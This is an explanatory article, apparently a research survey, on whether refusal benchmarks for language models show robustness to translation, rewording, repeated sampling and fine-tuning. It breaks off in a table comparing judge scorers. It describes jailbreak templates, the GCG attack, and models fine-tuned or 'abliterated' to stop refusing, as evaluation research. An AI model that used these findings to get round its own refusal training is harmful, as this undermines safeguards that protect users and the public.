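# Do refusal benchmarks for aligned language models measure robustness to distribution shift?

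## What is a refusal benchmark, and what would robustness to distribution shift mean?

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests together with a rule for scoring a language model's answers. The result is usually the percentage of requests that the model declined, which developers and researchers use to describe how safe the model is and to rank it against others. In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which people trained or tested a system and the inputs it later meets. A system is robust to a shift if it behaves the same way despite the difference. Real requests come in wordings and languages other than the benchmark's, sometimes in code, and if a model's weights (its numerical parameters) are public, they may go to a copy that somebody has retrained. Whether a refusal percentage also holds in those cases is an empirical question.

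### How a model comes to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a dangerous request, a base model may answer it, write another question, or drift to an unrelated topic. Alignment is the later training that makes the model respond as its developer wants. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) defines an aligned model as one whose output follows its developer's rules and guidelines. By this definition, aligned models may refuse different requests, because developers disagree about the rules. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models, and only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused requests for legal advice. Most of the others answered them, which lowered their refusal scores but did not necessarily break their developers' rules.

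Refusal training is the part of alignment that deals with harmful requests, and it usually has two stages. The supervised stage adjusts the model's weights to make ideal answers more likely, and the ideal answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The preference stage uses comparisons between pairs of answers. Some developers turn the comparisons into a reward and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, builds its pairs by having the model answer each harmful prompt three times. If the model produces both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred answer in the pair and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected one.

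The refusal examples are a small part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training recipe for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety collections in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. How the model responds to a request unlike any of these depends on how it generalises. One hypothesis, called mismatched generalisation, is that a model's abilities generalise to kinds of input where its safety training does not.

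The training clearly works on ordinary benchmark prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the same SORRY-Bench requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. The base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of them, and the Instruct version to 3.0% after supervised training. The rate rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after the final reinforcement stage. Most of the base model's other answers were presumably not refusals, since a base model can also fail to help by rambling.

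A model can also answer safely without refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a change that OpenAI made with GPT-5. Its earlier method taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer reward is r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, and a safe partial answer can get a higher reward than a bare refusal. The paper's motivating example is a small distribution shift. OpenAI's o3, trained with the older method, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. It refused the bluntly worded request and fully answered the neutrally worded one.

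This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Olmo 3 is an extreme case, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released every training stage, checkpoint and data point along with the finished models. A company that serves a model from its own computers can also filter its inputs and outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls such filters system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences such as refusal training. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filters off. The only protection then left is trained refusal, which they can remove with further training.

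### The parts of a benchmark

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe a benchmark as a set of forbidden prompts plus a method of evaluating the answers. Including two choices this description leaves implicit, a benchmark has four parts: a prompt set, the decoding settings used to generate answers, a judge that labels them, and an aggregate score computed from the labels.

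Five prompt sets come up often. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 harmful instructions. According to *AdaSteer* (2025), it was originally meant for finding a single string of text that would make a model attempt as many of them as possible. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and is used to compare automated attacks and defences under common conditions. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics and tracks attacks and defences on a public leaderboard. StrongREJECT has 313 requests and measures whether a jailbreak (an input that gets round refusal training) yields anything useful to the person who tries it. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and adds 20 rewritten versions of each request, or 8,800 rewrites in all, to measure refusal across topics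 and styles.

Only SORRY-Bench is mainly about refusal. The other four came out of research on attacks, which uses the score on direct requests, the originals in plain English, as a control. That score can mean little on its own. For example, Souly and colleagues included a request in StrongREJECT only after checking that the latest models from the major providers refused it, so we learn almost nothing when those models refuse nearly 100% of the unaltered requests.

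The five sets also overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. SORRY-Bench is the exception, with only 26 of its 440 requests identical to earlier ones. The requests are also similar in form. Xie and colleagues point out that every AdvBench prompt is an imperative, and they wrote their own 440 original requests as imperatives too. Beyer and colleagues describe the common datasets as short, single-turn and in English only, typically with 100 to 500 harmful prompts, few enough for sampling error to matter. Most published refusal rates are measured on this distribution of requests.

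Decoding settings govern how the model picks each next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks at random, with more variation at a higher "temperature", and is closer to how people actually use chatbots. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, and Beyer and colleagues call it the dominant choice in robustness research, but it can hide how much a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of an answer could change attack success by up to 30% under the string-matching metrics of earlier work, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments). Some models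 also let users turn visible reasoning on or off. When Latif and colleagues turned it on in Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight family, the rate of harmful final answers rose at all four sizes they tested, with the same weights and prompts. The largest increase was from 31.7% to 40.8%.

The judge is the person, program or model that labels each answer, and its definitions decide what the final number means. In SORRY-Bench an answer counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the harmful request, even when it opens with an apology. Everything else counts as refusal, including a cheerful "sure" with nothing behind it. StrongREJECT has a graded score instead:

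score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A vague answer and a refusal can both score 0.

The aggregate score is most often one of two proportions. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get an answer judged harmful. HarmBench computes it, for N test cases, as

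ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(answerᵢ),

where c is 1 if the judge finds the harmful behaviour in the answer and 0 if not. People often treat ASR as one minus the refusal rate, and sometimes it is, but only if the judge has no third label. In the Llama test above, the judge labelled 83.1% of answers as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliance. The ASR is 5.9% if partial answers count as harmless and 16.8% if they count as harmful. Models that give safe partial answers in the manner of GPT-5 widen this middle ground, so a falling refusal rate need not mean a rising ASR.

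### Defining robustness

The vocabulary for distribution shift comes largely from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separated two quantities that people had been calling by one name, and both also apply to refusal. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a set of changes such as blur, fog and noise, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the most damaging small change, chosen for that classifier.

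Let P be the distribution of requests that a benchmark represents, and R(P) the model's refusal rate on it. Let Q be a shifted distribution, for example the same requests after translation, and R(Q) the refusal rate there. R(P) is the baseline score and R(Q) the shifted score. The robustness gap is

gap = R(P) − R(Q).

With several changes there are several shifted distributions, Q₁ to Qₖ, and two ways to summarise them:

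average = (1/k) × [R(Q₁) + … + R(Qₖ)]

worst case = the smallest of R(Q₁), …, R(Qₖ)

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 98 when they are direct, 90 when they are reworded and 60 when they take some third form. The gap from the direct form is 8 points for the rewording and 38 for the third form. The average refusal rate over all three forms is about 83%, and the lowest rate is 60%. The average over the two changed forms alone is 75%, so it is worth checking whether a reported average includes the direct form, because including it raises the figure.

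The share of requests that the model refuses in all three forms can be lower than 60%. Of 100 requests, the model fails to refuse 2 in the direct form, 10 in the reworded form and 40 in the third. If every request that fails in either of the first two forms also fails in the third, the model refuses 60 in all three. If no request fails in more than one form, it refuses only 48 in all three. If failures are independent, it refuses about 53. Finding the actual share requires results for each request, not just the refusal rate for each form. This share is the relevant measure when a person can try all three forms and keep whichever works, and adding more forms can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

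Any worst case is therefore the worst within a stated set of inputs. Beyer and colleagues set aside "true" worst-case robustness, which would require that no input produces a forbidden output. Image researchers can at least limit how much an attacker may alter each pixel. Beyer and colleagues note that for language there is no agreed measure of how hard a model is to break, so researchers rank models against the attacks they have. Chao and colleagues point out that when researchers develop attacks on an undefended model and reuse them on a defended one, the success rate is only a lower bound on what an attack designed for the defence could achieve, so the refusal rate under these reused attacks is an upper bound on refusal in the worst case.

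A gap in scores also has to be interpreted alongside the scores themselves. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first model is more robust in the paper's sense because its gap is smaller, but the second is still more accurate under the shift. In refusal benchmarks, a model that refuses nothing has a gap of zero. A model that refuses everything also has a gap of zero, and it gets a perfect score on harmful requests. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests to check whether a model wrongly refuses them, which is called over-refusal.

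### Natural shift, adversarial shift and changed weights

The same distribution shift can be accidental, as when a person in Mogadishu types a harmful request in Somali, or deliberate, as when someone tries one language after another until the model complies. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how models treat requests that would shift power between groups, cites earlier evidence that non-English prompts got past safety training both when users simply wrote in a lower-resource language (one with little training text) and when someone combined a translated request with a jailbreak instruction. The two cases call for different measures because the inputs are selected differently. An average weighted by how often ordinary users send each kind of input describes what they will encounter, but the worst case is the relevant figure for someone who searches for a wording that works.

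Refusal benchmarks mostly test stand-ins for natural shift. The translations in SORRY-Bench are rewritings of the English originals, and a Somali speaker's actual requests may differ in topic and phrasing as well as in language. Image research by Taori and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They call a shift natural if it relies on unmodified images and synthetic if someone altered the images for the test. Across 204 models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

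A shift can change the mix of topics without changing how requests are worded. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, beside the frequency of each topic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, 84.8% of those for sexual content and 80.6% of those about violence or extremism. Counting the four topics equally gives an overall refusal rate of about 90%. Weighting the same four rates by frequency gives about 85%, because sexual content is far more common in WildChat than the other three topics.

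Each of these comparisons measures robustness only if refusal is still the right response after the change. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but a change in the prompt's surface form makes the model less likely to refuse.

That paper's method trains the model to refuse the disguised request in the same way as the direct one. If a rewording makes a harmful request harmless or unintelligible, a lower refusal rate is not a failure.

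Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, is a different kind of shift because it changes the model, not the requests. Write R(θ, P) for the refusal rate of a model with weights θ on requests from P. A test of rewording or translation compares R(θ, P) with R(θ, Q), while a test of fine-tuning compares R(θ, P) with R(θ′, P), where θ′ is the new set of weights. A test can also combine both shifts and measure R(θ′, Q). The Olmo 3 results show how much the weights alone can change a score. One of the versions Latif and colleagues tested that had gone through reinforcement learning straight from the base model gave harmful answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, against 3.0% for the supervised Instruct checkpoint. Souly and colleagues found that few of their jailbreaks worked on the first three models they tried, so they added Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral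 trained to remove the safety tuning, and it often gave detailed harmful answers. A benchmark score applies only to the weights tested, and the developer of an open-weight model does not control which weights people run.

### Three claims a score could support

If a developer reports that a model refuses 98% of a benchmark's requests, a reader could interpret that figure in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

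- The level claim: the baseline score predicts how often the model will refuse under a given shift, either because the rate stays about the same or because it falls by a known amount.
- The order claim: if one model has a higher baseline score than another, it will also refuse more under the shift, whatever happens to the two levels.
- The description claim: the score reports what the model did with these prompts, under these settings and in the eyes of this judge.

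The order claim can hold even when the level claim fails. Taori and colleagues found that all 78 of their ordinary models were less accurate on ImageNetV2, a fresh replication of the standard ImageNet test set, so the original scores were too high as estimates of the new ones. But the better models stayed better, and a fitted line predicted the new scores almost perfectly from the original ones. A fixed image benchmark was therefore informative about a shift it did not contain. Establishing this took dozens of models, each scored on both test sets, and a small gap for one model could not have shown it. The result also doesn't settle whether the same is true of refusal, where someone may be choosing the inputs to make the model fail.

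The level claim and the order claim need different evidence. Testing one model on direct and translated requests provides evidence about the level claim only for that model and that translation. Testing the order claim requires a range of models under the same shift, preferably with baseline scores that are not all close to 100%, because a ranking of nearly tied models is mostly noise. The two claims also need separate tests when the model's weights change. Benchmark scores might predict a model's refusal rate after fine-tuning, only which of two models keeps more of its refusals, or neither.

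The description claim is the default, and most benchmarks don't support a stronger one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 of them as tests of already known risks with predetermined triggers. Only five fell into the group for documented problems that safety evaluation tends to neglect, which includes distribution shift. They criticize benchmark reporting for conflating "resistance to specific prompts" with safety in general, and recommend "observed frequency" where many papers now use "probability". That wording is right for a refusal rate reported without a score under distribution shift.

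## What does a high refusal rate establish?

Refusing all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench suggests that a model would refuse nearly any direct request of the same kind, as long as nobody translates the request or retrains the model. This evidence is limited because the benchmark contains only some of the requests people could make, and a single run samples only one of the many answers the model could give to each.

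### Zero failures in 100 prompts

Suppose a model fails to refuse a share p of all such requests, and the 100 prompts are independent random draws from those requests. Its probability of a perfect score is then (1 − p)^100. A model that fails on 1% of such requests therefore still has about a 37% chance of a perfect score.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard exact interval for a proportion. Its 95% version allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

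(1 − p)^100 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 3.6%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the upper limit after zero failures in n trials as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. People who care only about the upper limit often put the whole 5% on that side, which gives 3.0% for 100 prompts. This is the source of the "rule of three", by which the limit is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates on this basis that 520 refusals out of 520 on AdvBench would allow a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one request in 174.

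The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent trial. If the 100 prompts are really 20 requests in five near-identical versions each, and the model always treats the five alike, there are only 20 independent trials and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or about 17%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. (AdvBench has enough duplicates that researchers often use a 50-request subset.) The usual correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the example m is 5 and ρ is 1, so the 100 prompts count as 20. Much weaker correlation also matters if the groups are large. Kaur shows that with groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1, a benchmark's effective size is only 29% of its nominal size. The correction is a rough guide, since the design effect is a formula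 for variance and the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials.

The assumption of random draws is harder to repair. Benchmark authors write or select their prompts, so the 3.6% refers to a hypothetical population of requests like the ones they chose. Kaur points out that a perfect score on one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. A model could fail on requests that almost never appear in the benchmark but make up most of what people send. More prompts from the same source would narrow the interval but not solve this problem, so even a very large benchmark could not establish the level claim by itself.

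Ranking two models takes far more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. In Kaur's example, one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. A comparison on 520 prompts would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reading the counts off a chart, they estimated that o1 did better on both StrongREJECT (274 of 313 against 247) and XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that tests for over-refusal (232 against 222). Only the StrongREJECT difference was statistically significant, since a gap as large as the one on XSTest would arise about 12% of the time between equally good models. The results on these public datasets were therefore not enough to show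 that o1 was better in both respects, although OpenAI's larger internal tests supported that conclusion.

### Small samples and different set-ups

Many published results use fewer prompts than the 100 to 500 in a typical dataset. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Because papers use different subsets, a reader may have to rerun two experiments to compare their results.

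Small datasets can be justified because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt. Beyer and colleagues concede that 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works if it breaks the model nearly every time. A small sample is a problem mainly when the effect is also small, as it usually is when comparing models that all refuse nearly everything.

Two results can also differ because the tests were set up differently. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 HarmBench prompts. They repeated the run five times, changing one detail each time: the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), the numerical precision of the weights, the filter on which strings the attack may use, or the system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation).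 The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the prompts with a system message, but only 47% without one.

All six runs used the same prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the differences, though chance in the attack's search may account for some of the smaller ones. A careful researcher might have used any of the set-ups with a system message. A paper that reported only the run without the message would have made the model look much more robust than the other runs did. In another test, against the older Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. Scores on direct requests probably vary less, because models refuse most of those under any reasonable set-up. But if a baseline score and a shifted score come from different papers, a robustness gap of 10 or 15 points may be due to the template.

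### Asking the same question again

A benchmark that records one answer per prompt doesn't show what happens when somebody sends the same request repeatedly. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^K,

which is about 63% for 100 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula and warn that it need not describe requests of different difficulty. Independence is reasonable if each try starts a new conversation, but an equal 1% for every request is not. Suppose a model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the other 99. Its average failure rate is also 1%, yet asking again changes nothing. The effect of repetition depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts, which a single run cannot show.

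Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, unaltered, to five open-weight models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
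|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A high greedy refusal rate clearly does not establish that a model will keep refusing over repeated tries. Four of these models have greedy scores of 98% or better, but after 10,000 tries the share of requests that they never answered harmfully ranges from 26% to 82%. There is more support for using greedy scores to rank models, since apart from one tie the models come in the same order in both columns. But the greedy rates for the last three models correspond to only five, three and one requests, so the agreement could easily be luck. The order also depends on the number of tries. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples, but less safe after 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated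 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise found that comparisons between models changed under repeated sampling, and that every model sometimes failed despite a high initial score.

Some of the increase may come from the judge. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag about 63% of requests to a model that never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate on Olmo's refusals was lower than that, but the rate may differ between models. Nguyen and colleagues got a smaller result that is easier to check. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times. Their strictest judge found no harmful answers with one answer per request, but with 100 it found at least one for half of the requests. That figure was about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

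Few people would ask a question 10,000 times by hand, and a company that serves a model can notice and block such repeated requests. Nobody can block them on a downloaded model, where another try requires only computing time and the work of finding the harmful answer among the refusals.

Sampling more answers per prompt can reveal more vulnerable prompts even when the average failure rate stays the same. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled Qwen2.5 7B on the prompts of AIRBench, another safety benchmark. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% of answers were unsafe, but the number of such prompts roughly doubled to 1,554. The average describes the risk when a user asks once, but the number of vulnerable prompts is closer to what matters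 when someone keeps trying.

Published reports do not always give enough detail to calculate both. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports at least one harmful response to each of four prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per prompt. The total number of harmful responses could be anywhere from four to 20 out of 1,640, and Anthropic did not publish the count.

### Harmful probability behind a refusal

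Sampling thousands of answers is expensive, and very rare ones may still not appear. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, calculate from the model's own probabilities instead. A model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of any one answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The full tree is far too large to compute, so their method, called bounded continuation analysis, builds a small part of it:

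1. Starting from the prompt, keep the most likely next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two of them.
2. Do the same after each token kept, to a depth of eight tokens. This gives at most 2⁸ = 256 beginnings of answers.
3. Have a judge, here the model Qwen2.5 7B, label each beginning as harmful or safe.
4. Add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

Suppose a model's two most likely first tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15. Every continuation of the first is a refusal, but two thirds of the probability after the second leads to a harmful answer. Sampling would therefore produce a harmful answer that begins with the second token with probability 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10. A benchmark that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would record a refusal every time.

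The method treats the probability of discarded branches as unknown rather than redistributing it among the others, so the sum is a lower bound on the harmful probability at that depth, if the judge's labels are right. Nazeri and colleagues use this bound to show that a model's refusal is not absolute. They tested a question to Llama 3.2 3B about robbing banks at one temperature setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one between zero and 10%. A partial tree built with the same computing budget raised the lower limit to about one in a million, which rules out zero but still leaves a very wide range.

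Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and four open-weight models. All four had an attack success rate of 0% with greedy decoding, but their harmful mass ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B, a hundredfold difference. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B both had a harmful mass of 0.004. The attack success rates did not show this difference largely because of greedy decoding. If 0.211 is the average over the 100 requests, as it seems to be, about one in five answers sampled from Mistral would begin harmfully, and a single ordinary run at temperature 1 would have revealed the problem without any tree. The tree is more useful for distinguishing between models whose harmful answers are rare.

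Harmful mass on direct requests did not reliably show which model was more robust either. The same researchers put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the highest harmful mass any template produced. It was 0.906 and 0.907 for the two Qwen models, 0.782 for Mistral and 0.144 for Llama. Mistral had about 50 times as much harmful mass as either Qwen model on direct requests, but less than either under the templates. Llama had the least in both cases. With four models, one can say only that the order on direct requests held for Llama and reversed between Mistral and the Qwen models, even though harmful mass is a much finer measurement than a refusal rate.

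The researchers also checked the method against sampled answers. For 30 of the requests in all 18 templates, they drew 100 full answers from each model and had a different judge label them. Prompts with more harmful mass tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. This supports using the method to decide which prompts to investigate, but it doesn't validate the figures for direct requests, since every prompt in the check was in a template.

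Eight tokens are only a few words and rarely contain anything dangerous, so the judge's verdict is largely a guess about whether the model has begun to comply. A model may start to comply and then stop, and a refusal that turns into an answer in its second sentence would count as safe. Keeping only two tokens at each step also discards many unlikely openings, where a well-trained model's harmful answers would be. A different judge could change all the numbers. The models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and whether much larger models would show similar differences is unknown. The method needs the models' token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models better than those behind a company's interface.

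### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Most benchmark prompts don't need hundreds of samples. If a model has refused one request 50 times and another 25 times out of 50, another sample of the second is usually worth more. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, turn this idea into a procedure. Each prompt has its own unknown refusal probability, θ, and the method starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it after every answer. If the prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution and the model refuses r times in n answers, the updated distribution is

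Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), five refusals out of five give only a 26% probability that θ is above 0.95. Fifty refusals out of 50 raise it to 93%. The procedure then estimates how many of the benchmark's prompts have a θ above a chosen threshold. At each step, it samples the prompt whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

How many samples the procedure saves depends on the refusal-rate threshold. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. With a threshold of 0.95, their procedure did no better than sampling every prompt equally, because the model refused most prompts nearly every time, and it took many samples to confirm that each prompt's refusal rate was above 95%. With a threshold of 0.8 or lower, a few answers were enough to confirm that those prompts were above it,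 and the procedure needed 54% to 84% fewer samples. The procedure can also compare two models by sampling both on the same prompts. In a simulation with very few samples, it picked the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal sampling.

The estimates also give a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the 100 requests less than 2% of the time. In a single run, such a request would look like one failure among 100, indistinguishable from a chance failure on a request that the model usually refuses. Kher and colleagues call it a systematic safety failure. However, OpenAI may be content for the model to answer that request, and repeated sampling cannot show whether this is so.

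Two other methods also save samples. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* predicts from a prompt's text whether a model will later fail on it. Qwen2.5 7B eventually failed on 16.0% of the prompts it had passed five times, but on 40.8% of the tenth that the prediction ranked as riskiest. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched their brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, though it requires access to the model's weights. All these methods reduce the number of samples needed to learn how a model responds to a given set of prompts. Kher and colleagues treat the benchmark as fixed, so their intervals do not cover requests outside it.

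### What a high score is good for

A high refusal rate is strong evidence that a model does not fail often. Kaur measures the strength of a result by how much more probable it is under one failure rate than under another. A perfect score on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The same score is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore show that a model does not often answer direct requests of the kind tested, but not that harmful answers are as rare as the most dangerous topics might require.

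Results can carry over to new requests that come from the same source as the old ones. Angell and colleagues generated 7,725 paraphrases of StrongREJECT requests, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each, and used 30% of them to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split one set of paraphrases at random, so the two parts differed only by chance. The prediction also required a probability for each request, whereas a benchmark normally records one refusal or failure.

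The refusal rate is also useful as a minimum requirement. If a model answers many direct harmful requests, people can misuse it without a jailbreak, and its developer can send it back for more training without testing anything else.

It also works as a regression check, in which a developer runs the same prompts with the same settings and judge before and after changing a model. If the new version fails on six requests that the old one refused, and there are no changes in the other direction, the score falls by only six points in 100. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time, so the drop deserves investigation. Greedy decoding hid Mistral's harmful answers, but it suits this check because its results are more repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* compared the label from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B with the label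 from five runs, and the two agreed for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. With one sampled answer per prompt, a developer could see several refusals disappear between two runs of an unchanged model.

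## How much of the score comes from the judge?

A regression check works because the developer uses the same judge before and after a change to the model. Scores from different papers usually come from different judges, and one judge may label most of a set of answers unsafe while another labels most of them safe. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that scores from automated vulnerability scanners could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge.

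### What counts as a failure

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success for the attacker if it finds none. This takes almost no computation, but an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless. Another kind of judge is a classifier, a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, built from Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the answer, and outputs yes or no. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT instead use a general-purpose language model that grades answers by a written rubric. Some studies combine methods. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a study that first removes refusals by keyword and then uses Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to find violations of Meta's safety policy among the remaining answers.

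Judges of the same kind can still apply different standards. Some count any engagement with the request as a failure, some count violations of a policy, and some count only specific help that a person could use. Suppose somebody asks how to get into a cinema without paying, and the model answers: "I'm sorry, but I can't encourage that. People who do it usually choose a busy evening, when staff have less time to check tickets. Many cinemas have cheap days, which would be a better option." Three rubrics could give three results:

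- Under a rubric that counts any engagement, the answer is a failure, because it contains some information about the method.
- On a policy scale from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 are failures, the answer might get a 3 for partial compliance and count as safe.
- Under StrongREJECT's rule the answer is not a refusal, so its score is the average of its ratings for being specific and convincing. Ratings of 2 and 3 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5 become 0.25 and 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.375.

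A keyword match would record a refusal because of the first sentence. Each of these results is correct under its own definition of failure.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured the effect of such choices using the prompt sets and scorers of five benchmarks. A scorer is the judge model with its rubric, scale and threshold. They applied every scorer to the answers to every prompt set, which gave 25 combinations. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, which is a reason to expect them to agree.

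The study tested 13 open models: four ordinary instruction-tuned models, three "abliterated" variants (copies altered to stop them refusing) and six popular fine-tunes. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers received that same answer, so differences between scorers on one prompt set cannot come from sampling. The table shows how scorers rated the answers to one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions.

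| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | A policy violation, 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

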